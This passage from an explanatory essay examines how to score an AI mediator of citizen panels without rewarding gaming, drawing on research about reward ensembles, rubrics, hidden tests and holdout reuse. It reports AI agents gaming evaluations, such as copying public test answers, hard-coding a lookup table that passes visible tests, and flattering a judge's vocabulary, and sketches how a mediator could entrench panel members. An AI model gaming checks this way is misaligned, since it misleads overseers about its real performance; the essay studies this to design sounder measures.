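| | Retest | Reasons | Rebuttal | Dissent | Average | Minimum | At least 70 on everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 80 | 75 | 72 | 77 | 76 | 72 | Yes |
| Panel B | 98 | 96 | 95 | 15 | 76 | 15 | No |

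The panels have the same average because Panel B's three very high scores offset its 15. They get different results under both the minimum and the pass mark.

The rules also give a mediator different incentives. Under an average, a point on any marker counts the same, so the mediator will work on whichever marker is easiest to raise. If a reminder before the retest adds ten points and an honest reply to the farmers adds two for the same effort, it will send the reminder. Under a minimum, Panel B's mediator gains nothing from reminders while its dissent score is the lowest. It has to raise that score first, though it might do so by gaming it. A pass mark also makes the mediator work on its weak markers, but it doesn't reward improvement beyond 70. It also gives no credit for partial progress, so an optimizer that starts out failing several markers gets little feedback to learn from.

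The stricter rules penalize panels for random error. With 84 endorsers, a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, a panel whose true score is 75 percent on all four markers will fall below 70 percent on at least one of them about half the time.

### Passing all four

Suppose that a poor agreement has a 30 percent chance of passing any one marker and a sound agreement has a 90 percent chance. If the chances are independent, a poor agreement has a 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, chance of passing all four, and a sound one has a 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, chance. If a single exploit gets a poor agreement past two of the markers, those two act as one test, and its chance of passing all four rises to 0.3³, or 0.027.

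| Markers | Chance that a poor agreement passes | Passes expected from 1,000 gaming strategies | Sound share of the panels that pass, if half of all panels are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3 | 300 | 75% |
| Four, with no shared exploit | 0.0081 | 8 | 99% |
| Four, with one exploit serving two | 0.027 | 27 | 96% |
| Four, with one exploit serving all | 0.3 | 300 | 69% |

In the last row, passing four markers is weaker evidence than passing one. A poor agreement passes all four as easily as it passes one, while a sound agreement fails at least one of the four a third of the time. In practice, a sound agreement's results would also overlap across markers, since thoughtful people tend to do well on all of them. If they overlapped completely, the figure would return to 75 percent, and the three extra markers would add expense but no evidence.

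The 99 percent figure applies to panels that nobody has selected. An optimizer that searches 1,000 strategies should find about eight that pass all four markers, and is almost certain to find at least one. Adding two more independent markers would reduce the expected number to less than one, but a search of a million strategies would still find about 730. Only 53 percent of sound agreements would pass all six markers.

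Trying 1,000 strategies on real panels of 100 would take 100,000 people, though, so an optimizer would probably search mostly on simulated panels. It may also miss some exploits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automated scoring, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in an AI judge. Models in training never exploited two of them. They began exploiting the other six after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer when a bias had less to do with the task.

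### Shared exploits

A shared exploit is a gaming strategy that raises several markers at once. The table lists the probable effects of strategies from the earlier sections. Dissent has two columns, one for each way of scoring it. The entries are inferences, because no experiment has tried these strategies on all the markers.

| Strategy | Retest | Reasons | Rebuttal | Few open objections | Report with a reply |
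|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind people of their earlier answers | Up | – | – | – | – |
| Hand out stock reasons | – | Up | Perhaps up | – | – |
| Discredit critics in advance | Perhaps up | – | Up | Up | Down |
| Give everyone facts that favour a ban | Up | Up | Up | Up | Down |
| Give each person facts that fit their own answer | Up | Up | Up | Down | Up |
| Wear dissenters down | – | – | – | Up | Down |
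| Draft a mild minority report | – | – | – | Down | Up |

Most of the strategies raise only one or two markers, which supports combining the markers. But sending people one-sided facts can raise all four, whichever way the organisers score dissent. If the organisers want few objections, the mediator can send everyone facts that favour a ban. If they want a minority report, the mediator can also entrench the dissenters, who will then have plenty to write.

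One-sided facts have broad effects because they give people reasons and make them more certain. A simple model shows how certainty raises both retest stability and rebuttal resistance. Suppose each endorser's support for a ban varies from day to day along a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the endorser says yes whenever it is above 0. At a retest, 84 percent will say yes. A flawed rebuttal that lowers support by 0.5 leaves 69 percent saying yes. If the mediator raises everyone's average support to 2 without improving their reasoning, these figures rise to 98 and 93 percent.

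The model assumes that greater certainty makes views more stable. The study of Florida voters suggests that this depends on how ambivalent people are, so the effect on a real panel might be smaller or uneven.

### Markers that pull apart

Organisers could look for a marker that worsens when people become more certain without good reason. One candidate is the share of people who change their answer after a sound rebuttal. In the same model, suppose a sound rebuttal lowers support by 2. In the last row below, a mediator teaches people to spot flaws, so flawed rebuttals no longer affect them.

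| | Repeat their answer | Hold firm against a flawed rebuttal | Change their answer after a sound one | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mediation | 84% | 69% | 84% | 79% | 69% |
| After becoming more certain | 98% | 93% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| After learning to spot flaws | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

When the mediator only makes people more certain, their openness to sound rebuttals falls sharply. The average of the three markers still rises slightly, because the gains on the other two outweigh the loss. Including a marker that falls when the others are gamed therefore does little good if the organisers average the scores. If they use the lowest score instead, the mediator loses 19 points by making people more certain and gains 15 by teaching them.

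Other pairs of markers could work the same way. Organisers could check whether people repeat their answer when nothing has changed and whether they respond to new findings. A stubborn panel would fail the second check, and a panel that agrees with whatever it read last would probably fail the first if it had read anything between the two answers. Organisers could also require people to give reasons and to become less confident when their main reason turns out to be false.

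But a pair of opposing markers works only if a good agreement can satisfy both. Having few open objections and having a substantial minority report also pull in opposite directions, but no panel can do well on both, so the two rewards mostly cancel out. The two halves of a pair must also look alike. If the flawed rebuttals always came from the egg industry and the sound ones from vets, a mediator could teach people to believe vets and ignore the industry. People would need to judge the arguments if both kinds of rebuttal came from the same mix of sources and differed only in their arguments.

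### Ensembles of reward models

AI developers have experimented with combined scores for years, mostly by training several reward models and pooling their predictions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data from different random starting points and used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. They used a much larger model as a stand-in for people's true preferences.

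When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, selecting by the mean score eventually picked worse answers. A mean doesn't stop an optimizer from exploiting one faulty scorer that gives far too high a score. Selecting by the lowest score avoided the problem, as did a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ × variance

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. With a λ of 0.01, Panel A would score 75.9 and Panel B 63.6. When Coste and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among its answers, both rules reduced the problem, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour.

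Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences collected from people. Combining reward models helped, especially when their training had differed from the earliest stage, but the models still shared some errors. Lists appeared in about 8 percent of the answers people had compared, and in about half of a chatbot's answers after it was trained against the combined reward models. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Every reward model gave high scores to these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

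Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum worked less well than other rules, although the differences were generally small. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) favors the minimum. Which rule works better probably depends on how often a single scorer goes badly wrong, and none of these rules helps when every scorer makes the same mistake.

In the earlier model, M = G + error, half of a high score reflects quality if quality and error have equal variances. Averaging four markers with independent errors raises this share to 80 percent. If the errors of each pair of markers have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because certainty inflates all the markers, the share rises to only 62 percent, and adding more such markers could never raise it above 67 percent.

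Agreement markers measure different things, whereas the reward models in an ensemble are all trained to predict the same preferences, so the markers' errors may overlap less. But the markers all come from the same people after conversations with the same mediator, so some overlap is likely.

### Rubrics with many criteria

Developers now often train models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer satisfies, so it is close to an average of markers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical questions, using a fairly accurate judge. They then had three leading AI models compare its answers with those of the original model.

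The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent without it. The trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9 percent to things it should avoid, such as errors.

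Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and they trained only one model in each condition. But the four agreement markers have the same imbalance. They reward a repeated answer, a reason, a firm response and a report, and none penalizes a false figure about egg prices.

The study also suggests a weakness in the rule that every marker must pass. In about a third of the cases where a judge wrongly credited a criterion, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. A person assessing whether a panel "has stable, well-reasoned views" might make the same mistake, so organisers should score each marker separately before applying the rule. *Checking the Checkers* offers some support for splitting up a judgment. It reports that a checklist judge trained better models than specialized reward models did, even though the checklist judge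 was less accurate on a standard test.

Rubrics can also reward the same trick more than once. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary and so satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. To counter this, they removed a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for their largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and still fell 16.4 points when each step used about half of the criteria.

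Near-duplicate criteria weaken this remedy. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Certainty raises both retest stability and rebuttal resistance, so organisers could average the two and count the result as one marker. In a plain average of four markers, this would reduce their combined weight from half to a third.

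*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that training suppresses tricks that work on few prompts and amplifies those that work on many. If the same holds for conversations with panel members, a mediator would be likely to learn to make people more certain, because that trick could work on almost anyone.

### What no marker measures

Even a perfectly accurate set of markers can do harm if it leaves something out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for employees in 1991. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. A teacher paid for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or creativity. When the tasks compete for the same time, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus for the easily measured part. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people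 who write contracts, since both have to translate what they want into something they can put into practice.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more extreme case, in which the AI optimizes only its reward. Their example is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Because people's attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Whichever two the designers reward, the total eventually drops below its starting point.

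We can use the same limit to work out the effect of adding markers. Suppose an agreement has four good qualities, each starting at 4.5, for a total of 18. None can fall below 0, and the AI moves as much attention as it can to the rewarded ones.

| Qualities rewarded | Final level of each rewarded quality | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

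Each additional measure improves the outcome, but the outcome is better than leaving the agreement alone only with the full set. Rewarding the minimum of the measures instead of their sum would lead to the same totals, because neither rule protects unmeasured qualities.

The theorem behind the example goes further. It shows that optimizing an incomplete measure can drive overall value arbitrarily low if raising any quality far enough eventually loses more value than it adds, and if an unmeasured quality can fall low enough. Losses may be smaller with a real panel, since people bring their own knowledge and can stop listening. But the model also assumes that the measured qualities can't be faked, which favors the markers.

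Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the total improves if people keep changing the measures to reward whichever qualities currently matter most, as long as the AI doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with the updates. Organisers could approximate this by interviewing some participants after each panel and adding a marker for whatever had suffered. For example, if people had stopped checking figures, the next reward could include a test of what they knew about egg prices.

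### Correlated proxies

Organisers will often justify a combined score by its correlation with careful interviews on earlier panels. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask how much such a correlation guarantees once an AI optimizes the score. Their method considers every possible true goal that has a correlation of r with the score under ordinary behaviour, and trains the AI to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the true goal is one of these, it improves by at least

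r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

where P is the rise in the score, in standard deviations, and D measures how far the AI's behaviour has moved from ordinary behaviour. Suppose the mediator has raised the score by one standard deviation:

| Correlation r | Guaranteed change in quality if D = 1 | If D = 4 | If D = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.80 | −0.24 | −0.90 |
| 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.15 | −0.33 |

If combining markers raises the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9, the mediator can change its behaviour more before the guarantee disappears. But a large enough change still removes the guarantee, which never covers behaviour that ordinary mediators don't show at all. A negative number means only that quality might have fallen.

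Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method in five simulated or language-model settings, including traffic control and a pandemic. It did better in the worst case than an earlier method that penalizes departures from ordinary behaviour. In the language-model setting, it also beat an ensemble of reward models, which improved the true score only a little. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they trained it for the same worst case they used to judge it. They used one score at a time, so the experiments don't show how to combine several markers.

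### Is another marker worth adding?

The usefulness of a new marker depends on how many of the poor agreements that pass the other markers fail the new one. Suppose that, among agreements that have passed the other markers, 90 percent of the sound ones and 30 percent of the poor ones pass the new marker. A pass then triples the odds that an agreement is sound. But if the exploit that got the poor agreements past the other markers also works on the new one, all of them pass it, and a pass slightly lowers the odds. This is why four markers did worse than one in the last row of the probability table.

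Organisers could estimate these rates before paying for a marker. They could run some panels with honest mediators and others with mediators instructed to game the existing markers, provided the participants consent and the question is of little consequence. Long interviews would confirm which agreements were poor. Suppose 12 poor agreements pass the existing markers. A new marker that rejects 9 of them and only one in ten of the sound agreements is well worth adding. A marker that rejects only one of the 12 adds almost nothing, although a report would seem more impressive if it said the panel had passed four tests instead of three.

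A marker about dissent is more likely to catch gamed endorsements than another measure of how firmly people hold their views. Confidence ratings, for instance, would be a third marker that rises with certainty. A check on whether the mediator's claims were true would probably catch more, since none of the other markers measures accuracy.

Even a good result in this trial would show only so much, because the gaming mediators weren't trying to pass the new marker. Once the marker's score becomes part of the reward, an optimizer will look for strategies that raise that score too, and the organisers would have to rerun the trial with mediators that are trying to pass it.

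## Does hiding measures from the AI make gaming harder?

An optimizer has no incentive to game a marker that never affects its reward and that it has no information about. Organisers could therefore reward a mediator for some markers and keep another as a hidden measure. For example, they could reward it when endorsers withstand the objection about egg prices, then ask the same endorsers about hens injuring one another in large flocks. They wouldn't tell the mediator about the second question or count the answers in its reward.

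### What organisers can hide

Secrecy can cover a whole measure or only some details of it.

| What stays secret | Example on the hen-cage panel | What the mediator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The test items | It knows that a rebuttal is coming, but not which one | Teach people to distrust all critics |
| The timing | It doesn't know whether the retest comes after one week or eight | Send reminders every few days |
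| Which marker counts | It knows that organisers will score one of the four | Work on whichever is easiest to raise |
| That a measure exists | It has never heard of the question about flocks | Raise the score by accident while gaming something else |

The hardest thing to hide about a measure is that it exists, because the people who answer its questions know about it and may mention it to an AI mediator that stays in touch with them.

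Leaving a marker out of the reward does more to prevent gaming than hiding it from the mediator. If the organisers count retest stability in the reward, training will strengthen whatever raises it, including reminders, even if nobody tells the mediator about the retest. The recommenders that El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated had no information about their test either, and selection still favoured the ones that exploited it. Training doesn't push the mediator to game a marker that isn't in the reward, even if the mediator knows about it. The mediator might still try if its instructions tell it to make the panel look good.

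### Public and private scores

The most direct recent evidence comes from AI agents that write code, because researchers can score the same program on tests the agent sees and tests it doesn't. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 census data on 600 people and asked them to write a program that would classify others. A public file contained data on another 200 people, along with the right answers, and the researchers kept data on 200 more private. After each attempt, the researchers told the agent its public score and asked it to improve that score. In all ten runs, the agents used the answers in the public file and reached a public score of 100 percent within ten rounds, while accuracy on the private data stayed near 81 percent.

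In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 13 agents 34 machine-learning tasks and ran each combination three times. An AI judge found that the agents had exploited the public answers in 403 of the 1,326 runs, including at least one run of every task. Mostly they copied the answers or trained on them. When the user applied stronger pressure, the first exploit came at about round 4 on average, rather than round 20. In a separate test, explicitly warning the agents not to exploit the answers reduced the share of runs in which they did so from 100 to 8.3 percent.

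These agents could look up the answers, but a mediator can't look up what a panel member will say next month. The researchers also prompted the agents rather than training them on the score. The experiment is good evidence that a private score can expose gaming, but weaker evidence about how often a mediator would game a public one.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied a less obvious kind of exploit. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an entire operating system. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the private tests combined the same features, as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues measured gaming as

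gap = share of visible tests passed − share of private tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but one leading agent's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the private tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the private ones, because features that worked separately failed when a query combined them.

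In another task, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates code into instructions that a computer can run. It produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to their correct outputs, and this passed 97 percent of the visible tests but none of the private ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the private ones. The search procedure kept the table because it compared versions only by their visible scores. Organisers who choose a mediator by its retest stability could discard a good one in the same way.

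The studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about which models cause more trouble. Chen and colleagues counted shortcuts and found that agents with better private scores exploited more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, but a gap also grows when a model can't make the features work together, and deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected. A panel's hidden score could likewise lag behind its rewarded score because the hidden question is harder, so organisers would need to know how large the gap is with an honest mediator.

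### Audit tests

Education researchers have long used a second test to check whether gains on the first are real. Koretz calls this an audit test. It covers the same subject with different questions, and teachers have little incentive to prepare pupils for it. In 1991, Koretz and colleagues reported on an American school district that had replaced its standardized test. Scores dropped when the new test arrived and recovered over the next few years. But when the researchers gave the old test again, pupils did worse on it than earlier pupils had when it still counted. The recovery seems to have come largely from preparation for the test in use.

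An audit of the hen-cage panel could compare changes on the rewarded objection with changes on a hidden one of similar difficulty:

| Share of endorsers who keep their view | Before optimization | After optimization | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded objection: egg prices | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| Hidden objection: injuries in large flocks | 68% | 70% | +2 points |

The gap has grown by 18 points. With 84 endorsers in each panel, the standard error of this increase is about 9 points if the four scores are independent, so the increase could still be due to chance. Averaging over four pairs of panels would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

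Even a reliable gap doesn't prove gaming, because a mediator that explained egg prices well and never mentioned flocks would produce the same table. The organisers should include a hidden item that draws on what the mediator supposedly taught. People who now understand prices should be able to answer an unfamiliar question about them, such as what a ban would do to the cost of school meals. People whom the mediator had drilled in one stock answer would do badly on that item.

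Finding no gap is harder to interpret. If the mediator has taught people to distrust all critics, they will resist both objections, and no gap will appear because the same trick works on both. Suppose 100 versions of the mediator get high rewarded scores. Fifty are honest, 30 use a trick that works only for egg prices, and 20 use one that works for any objection. If screening with the hidden item removes the 30 and, by bad luck, 5 honest versions, then 20 of the remaining 65, or 31 percent, are still gaming. That is better than the original 50 percent, but all the remaining gaming versions use a trick that can't be detected with the hidden item.

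A hidden measure would catch more gaming if it tended to fall when the AI gamed the rewarded marker. The share of people who change their minds when they hear a sound rebuttal is a better choice than another test of firmness, for the same reasons that it was useful in a combined score.

### Rewarding a surprise test

Organisers could also reward the result of a test but keep its content secret until the day. In 2006 the economist Edward Lazear asked when a school should announce what it will test, and compared this to whether police should announce where they will check for speeding. In his analysis, the answer depends on how difficult learning is.

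Suppose there are ten plausible objections to a ban. The organisers will test one, and the mediator earns 10 points if people can answer it. If the mediator doesn't know which one they will pick, preparing people for any single objection earns it 1 point on average.

| Cost of preparing people for one objection | If the organisers announce the objection | If they keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | It prepares people for that one | It prepares people for all ten |
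| 3 points | It prepares people for that one | It prepares people for none |

Secrecy gives much better results when honest preparation takes few points, and worse ones when it takes many. But the table leaves out gaming. Suppose the mediator can also use 3 points to teach people to distrust critics in general, so that they dismiss any objection. If the organisers announce the objection, preparing an honest answer takes only 0.5 points, fewer than teaching distrust. If they keep it secret, preparing honest answers to all ten takes 5 points, more than teaching distrust. Hiding the items stops the mediator from rehearsing one answer, but may make tricks that work on every item more attractive.

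Hiding which marker counts raises a similar problem. Ederer, Holden and Meyer analysed this in 2018 for a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier, while the employer doesn't. Under a transparent scheme, the worker concentrates on the easy task. A worker who can't tell which task will pay more can hedge by doing some of both. An opaque scheme can therefore reduce gaming, but it also exposes the worker to more risk.

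This depends on the worker disliking risk, but developers usually train AI systems to maximize their average reward. For such a system, an equal chance of being rewarded on either of two markers is worth the same as being rewarded on their average. With the gains from the earlier example (ten points for a reminder, two for an honest reply to dissenters), the mediator will send only reminders, as it would under an openly averaged score.

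The organisers could make the AI mediator act more like a cautious worker by rewarding each additional point less than the one before. If the reward were the square root of the points gained on whichever marker they drew, a mediator with ten units of effort would do best by spending about 8.3 on reminders and 1.7 on the reply, so most of its effort would still go into gaming.

### An experiment with secret formulas

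The best field evidence on secrecy comes from people, not AIs, gaming an algorithm. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner. A randomly chosen group learned only about this offer. Another group also saw the formula and could work out how much each extra call or text would earn or cost them.

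The researchers compared a standard prediction rule with one designed to allow for gaming. Across the three characteristics they tried to predict (income, intelligence and phone activity), the typical errors in dollars were as follows:

| | Standard rule | Rule that allows for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for being classified a certain way | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, with the formula secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
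| Reward, with the formula disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. People who knew only that they should act like high earners changed their behaviour in no clear direction. If anything, they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what high earners do. The estimates are noisy, but the pattern suggests that secrecy worked partly because people guessed wrong about how high earners behave.

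The second rule starts from a simple model of gaming. If the formula gives a behaviour a weight β, and c measures how quickly the cost of faking it rises, then

observed behaviour = natural behaviour + β / c

Texts are easy to fake, so they have a low c, and weighting them heavily would invite a lot of gaming. When predicting income, the second rule cut the weight on outgoing texts from 0.395 to 0.107 cents each, but the weight on outgoing calls only from 0.625 to 0.542. When disclosed, the second rule was 8 percent less accurate than the standard rule was when kept secret. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) estimates the loss from disclosure at 23 percent for standard rules and 9.3 percent for the more robust ones, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 points.

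Organisers could borrow this method by measuring how much effort it takes to raise each marker without improving agreement, then giving less weight to the markers that are easy to game. Retest stability would probably lose weight because reminders can raise it with little effort. This approach wouldn't depend on hiding the measures from the mediator, although a mediator might find easy ways to raise a marker that the organisers hadn't tested.

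The experiment probably overstates how well secrecy would work against an AI. Participants had a week to respond to each challenge, and they never received a secret challenge for a characteristic whose formula they had already seen. An AI mediator in training could receive a reward after each of thousands of conversations and learn by trial and error what raises it.

### Leakage

Developers can optimize for a hidden measure without adding it to the reward. Suppose they train 20 versions of the mediator, try each on a panel of 100 people, and release the version with the best hidden score. If all 20 have a true pass rate of 80 percent, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best of the 20 will score about 7.5 points above its true rate by luck alone. The developers could then truthfully report that 87.5 percent of the panel passed on a measure they never used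 in training, but this would mislead readers because the true rate is 80 percent.

A fresh panel would correct for the luck, but not for an exploit that selection had favored. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that choosing among outputs and rewriting a system's instructions are forms of optimization, as is training its parameters. In one production system Wahi describes, new instructions raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, mainly because the explanations imitated the vocabulary the judge preferred. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

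The chance that selection finds an exploit depends on how common the exploit is and how many versions developers try. If one version in a hundred happens to entrench people, a batch of 20 has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one such version, and a batch of 500 has a 99 percent chance.

The details of a hidden measure can also leak through people. A developer who sees the mediator fail on a question about flocks may, in good faith, add material about flocks to its training data. Panel members may ask the mediator about the odd question they received last week. If the organisers publish the question, later models may learn it from the web. Capable models may also recognise tests or try to learn how people score them, which is among the concerns that *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys.

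Complete secrecy also keeps developers from learning what went wrong and fixing it. Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, as the private tests did. For the database, this shrank the gap from 35 to 9 points, since the agent could now see which combinations failed. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Revealing part of a hidden measure can help an honest developer, but the benefit is unpredictable and the revealed part can no longer serve as a hidden check.

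### Reusing a hidden set

Developers usually check a version against a hidden test, change it in response to the result and check again, so each new version depends a little on the hidden data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to limit this dependence by controlling what developers learn from each check.

In their main method, an algorithm controls the developers' access to the hidden data. The developers submit a score they obtained on open data. If the score on the hidden data is similar, the algorithm only confirms this. If the two differ too much, it returns the hidden-data score with random noise added. Developers overfit when their result holds only for the open data. If the hidden set contains n independent samples from the same population, the number of checks for which it stays reliable grows exponentially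 with n, provided that the number of times the developers overfit grows no faster than n². Doubling the hidden set therefore allows them to overfit roughly four times as often. The exact numbers depend on how much error the developers will tolerate.

There is a simpler way to see why confirmations do little harm. Suppose everything the developers have learned so far can be written in k bits. There are then at most 2ᵏ different versions of the mediator they could have arrived at, so the chance that the hidden data mislead them about their latest version is at most

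2ᵏ × chance of being misled about a version chosen in advance

Developers might use a hidden set of 1,000 objections from past panels to check whether the mediator's drafts preserve dissent. If a typical version preserves 80 percent of them, a version chosen in advance has about a one-in-a-million chance of scoring at least 6 points too high. If the developers run 100 checks and see only "pass" or "fail" each time, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and the formula gives no guarantee. If they agree to retire the set after a second failure, there are only 5,051 possible sequences, and the chance that their final version's score is at least 6 points too high is at most about 0.5 percent.

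Dwork and colleagues also report that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the underlying population and chooses each question based on the previous answers. The more generous guarantee suits developers who accidentally overfit on only some of their attempts.

It also suits stored texts better than live panels. Each new version of a mediator has to talk to new people, so the organisers reuse only the list of questions. If they have 20 hidden rebuttals, the sample size for overfitting to them is 20, however many people answer, and such a small set can't support many checks.

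Neither method protects against shared exploits. The guarantees are that a score on the hidden set will be close to the score on the whole population it came from. A mediator that makes everyone stubborn would raise rebuttal resistance on every rebuttal in the population, and a reusable hidden set would accurately measure that increase.

### A right to know

Secrecy also has a drawback for the people whose agreement the organisers judge. If a government ignores a panel's recommendation because it failed a hidden test, the members can reasonably ask what the test was and whether it was fair. Björkegren and colleagues note that secret decision rules conflict with public demands for a right to explanation. The European Union's data-protection law, for instance, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. Whether this would cover a panel is a legal question,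 but panel members have a stronger moral claim to an explanation than people affected by most algorithms, because a panel is supposed to give people a say.

Organisers could also abuse secrecy. If nobody else knows which measure counts, they can look at all the results and announce the one that supports the policy they wanted. Defenders of a ban could cite the panel's high retest stability, while opponents could cite its poor performance on a hidden rebuttal.

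The usual reply is that the criteria can be public while the test items stay secret until use, just as pupils know an exam's syllabus and marking scheme but not its questions. The organisers could announce in advance that they will measure whether people resist flawed rebuttals and are persuaded by sound ones, and lodge the rebuttals with an independent body before the panel begins. Afterwards they would publish the rebuttals, the scoring and the results. Members could then object if a rebuttal classed as sound contained an error. Because the rebuttals were lodged beforehand, the organisers couldn't have chosen them after seeing the responses.

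The experiment in Kenya offers some support for this compromise, because participants in the secret condition knew what the app was meant to predict but not the formula. With the standard rule, knowing the aim did much less harm than also seeing the formula. The comparison is rough, since for income alone the error was lower when people knew the aim than when nothing was at stake.

Public criteria give up some secrecy because the mediator's developers can read them too. The developers learn that a measure exists, and an optimizer can learn which general tricks might raise its score. Publishing the rebuttals after each panel also means that the next panel needs new ones, which may be easier or harder. So to compare two mediators fairly, the organisers would have to test each new set of rebuttals on people who had never talked to either mediator.

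## Can agreement be checked without becoming a target?

A hidden measure is useful only while nobody trains or selects the mediator on its results. Organisers could make secrecy less important by limiting what the mediator can do to a panel, or by changing its reward so that it gains nothing by influencing people.

### Panels without the AI

On the hen-cage question, the organisers could randomly assign half the panels to the AI mediator and have the other half deliberate without it, using the same briefing material, time and questions. If 93 percent of endorsers repeat their answer with the mediator and 92 percent do so without it, the mediator probably had little effect on that rate. The organisers can make this comparison without knowing which answer is right or how the mediator influences people.

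Comparing panels that use the AI with panels that don't requires a lot of panels. Suppose 100 people deliberate with the AI and 100 without it, and about 70 percent support a ban. If everyone answers independently, the standard error of the difference in support is about 6.5 points. But people who deliberate together influence one another. If each hundred is split into groups of ten and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers give only as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 9 points.

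A clear difference from the comparison panels would show that the AI changed the result, but not whether the change was an improvement. A mediator that explains egg prices well and one that makes people stubborn could both raise retest stability ten points above those panels. If the organisers rewarded the mediator for beating the panels, it could game that difference too. Rewarding it for matching them would teach it to reproduce whatever people conclude without help, including their mistakes.

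### DeliberationBench

Organisers who can't afford comparison panels might use past deliberations instead. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of chatbots with that of four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The polls had 2,460 participants and covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave.

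Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, which was not instructed to persuade them, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

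About 44 percent of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinion tended to shift the same way as it had in the polls, both on the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and on the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such association, so talking to a chatbot or answering the questions twice is unlikely to explain it.

The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation of people's answers, had fallen by 0.13 in the polls, but after the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 on the policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was statistically significant by itself but not in comparison with the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations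 (+0.03).

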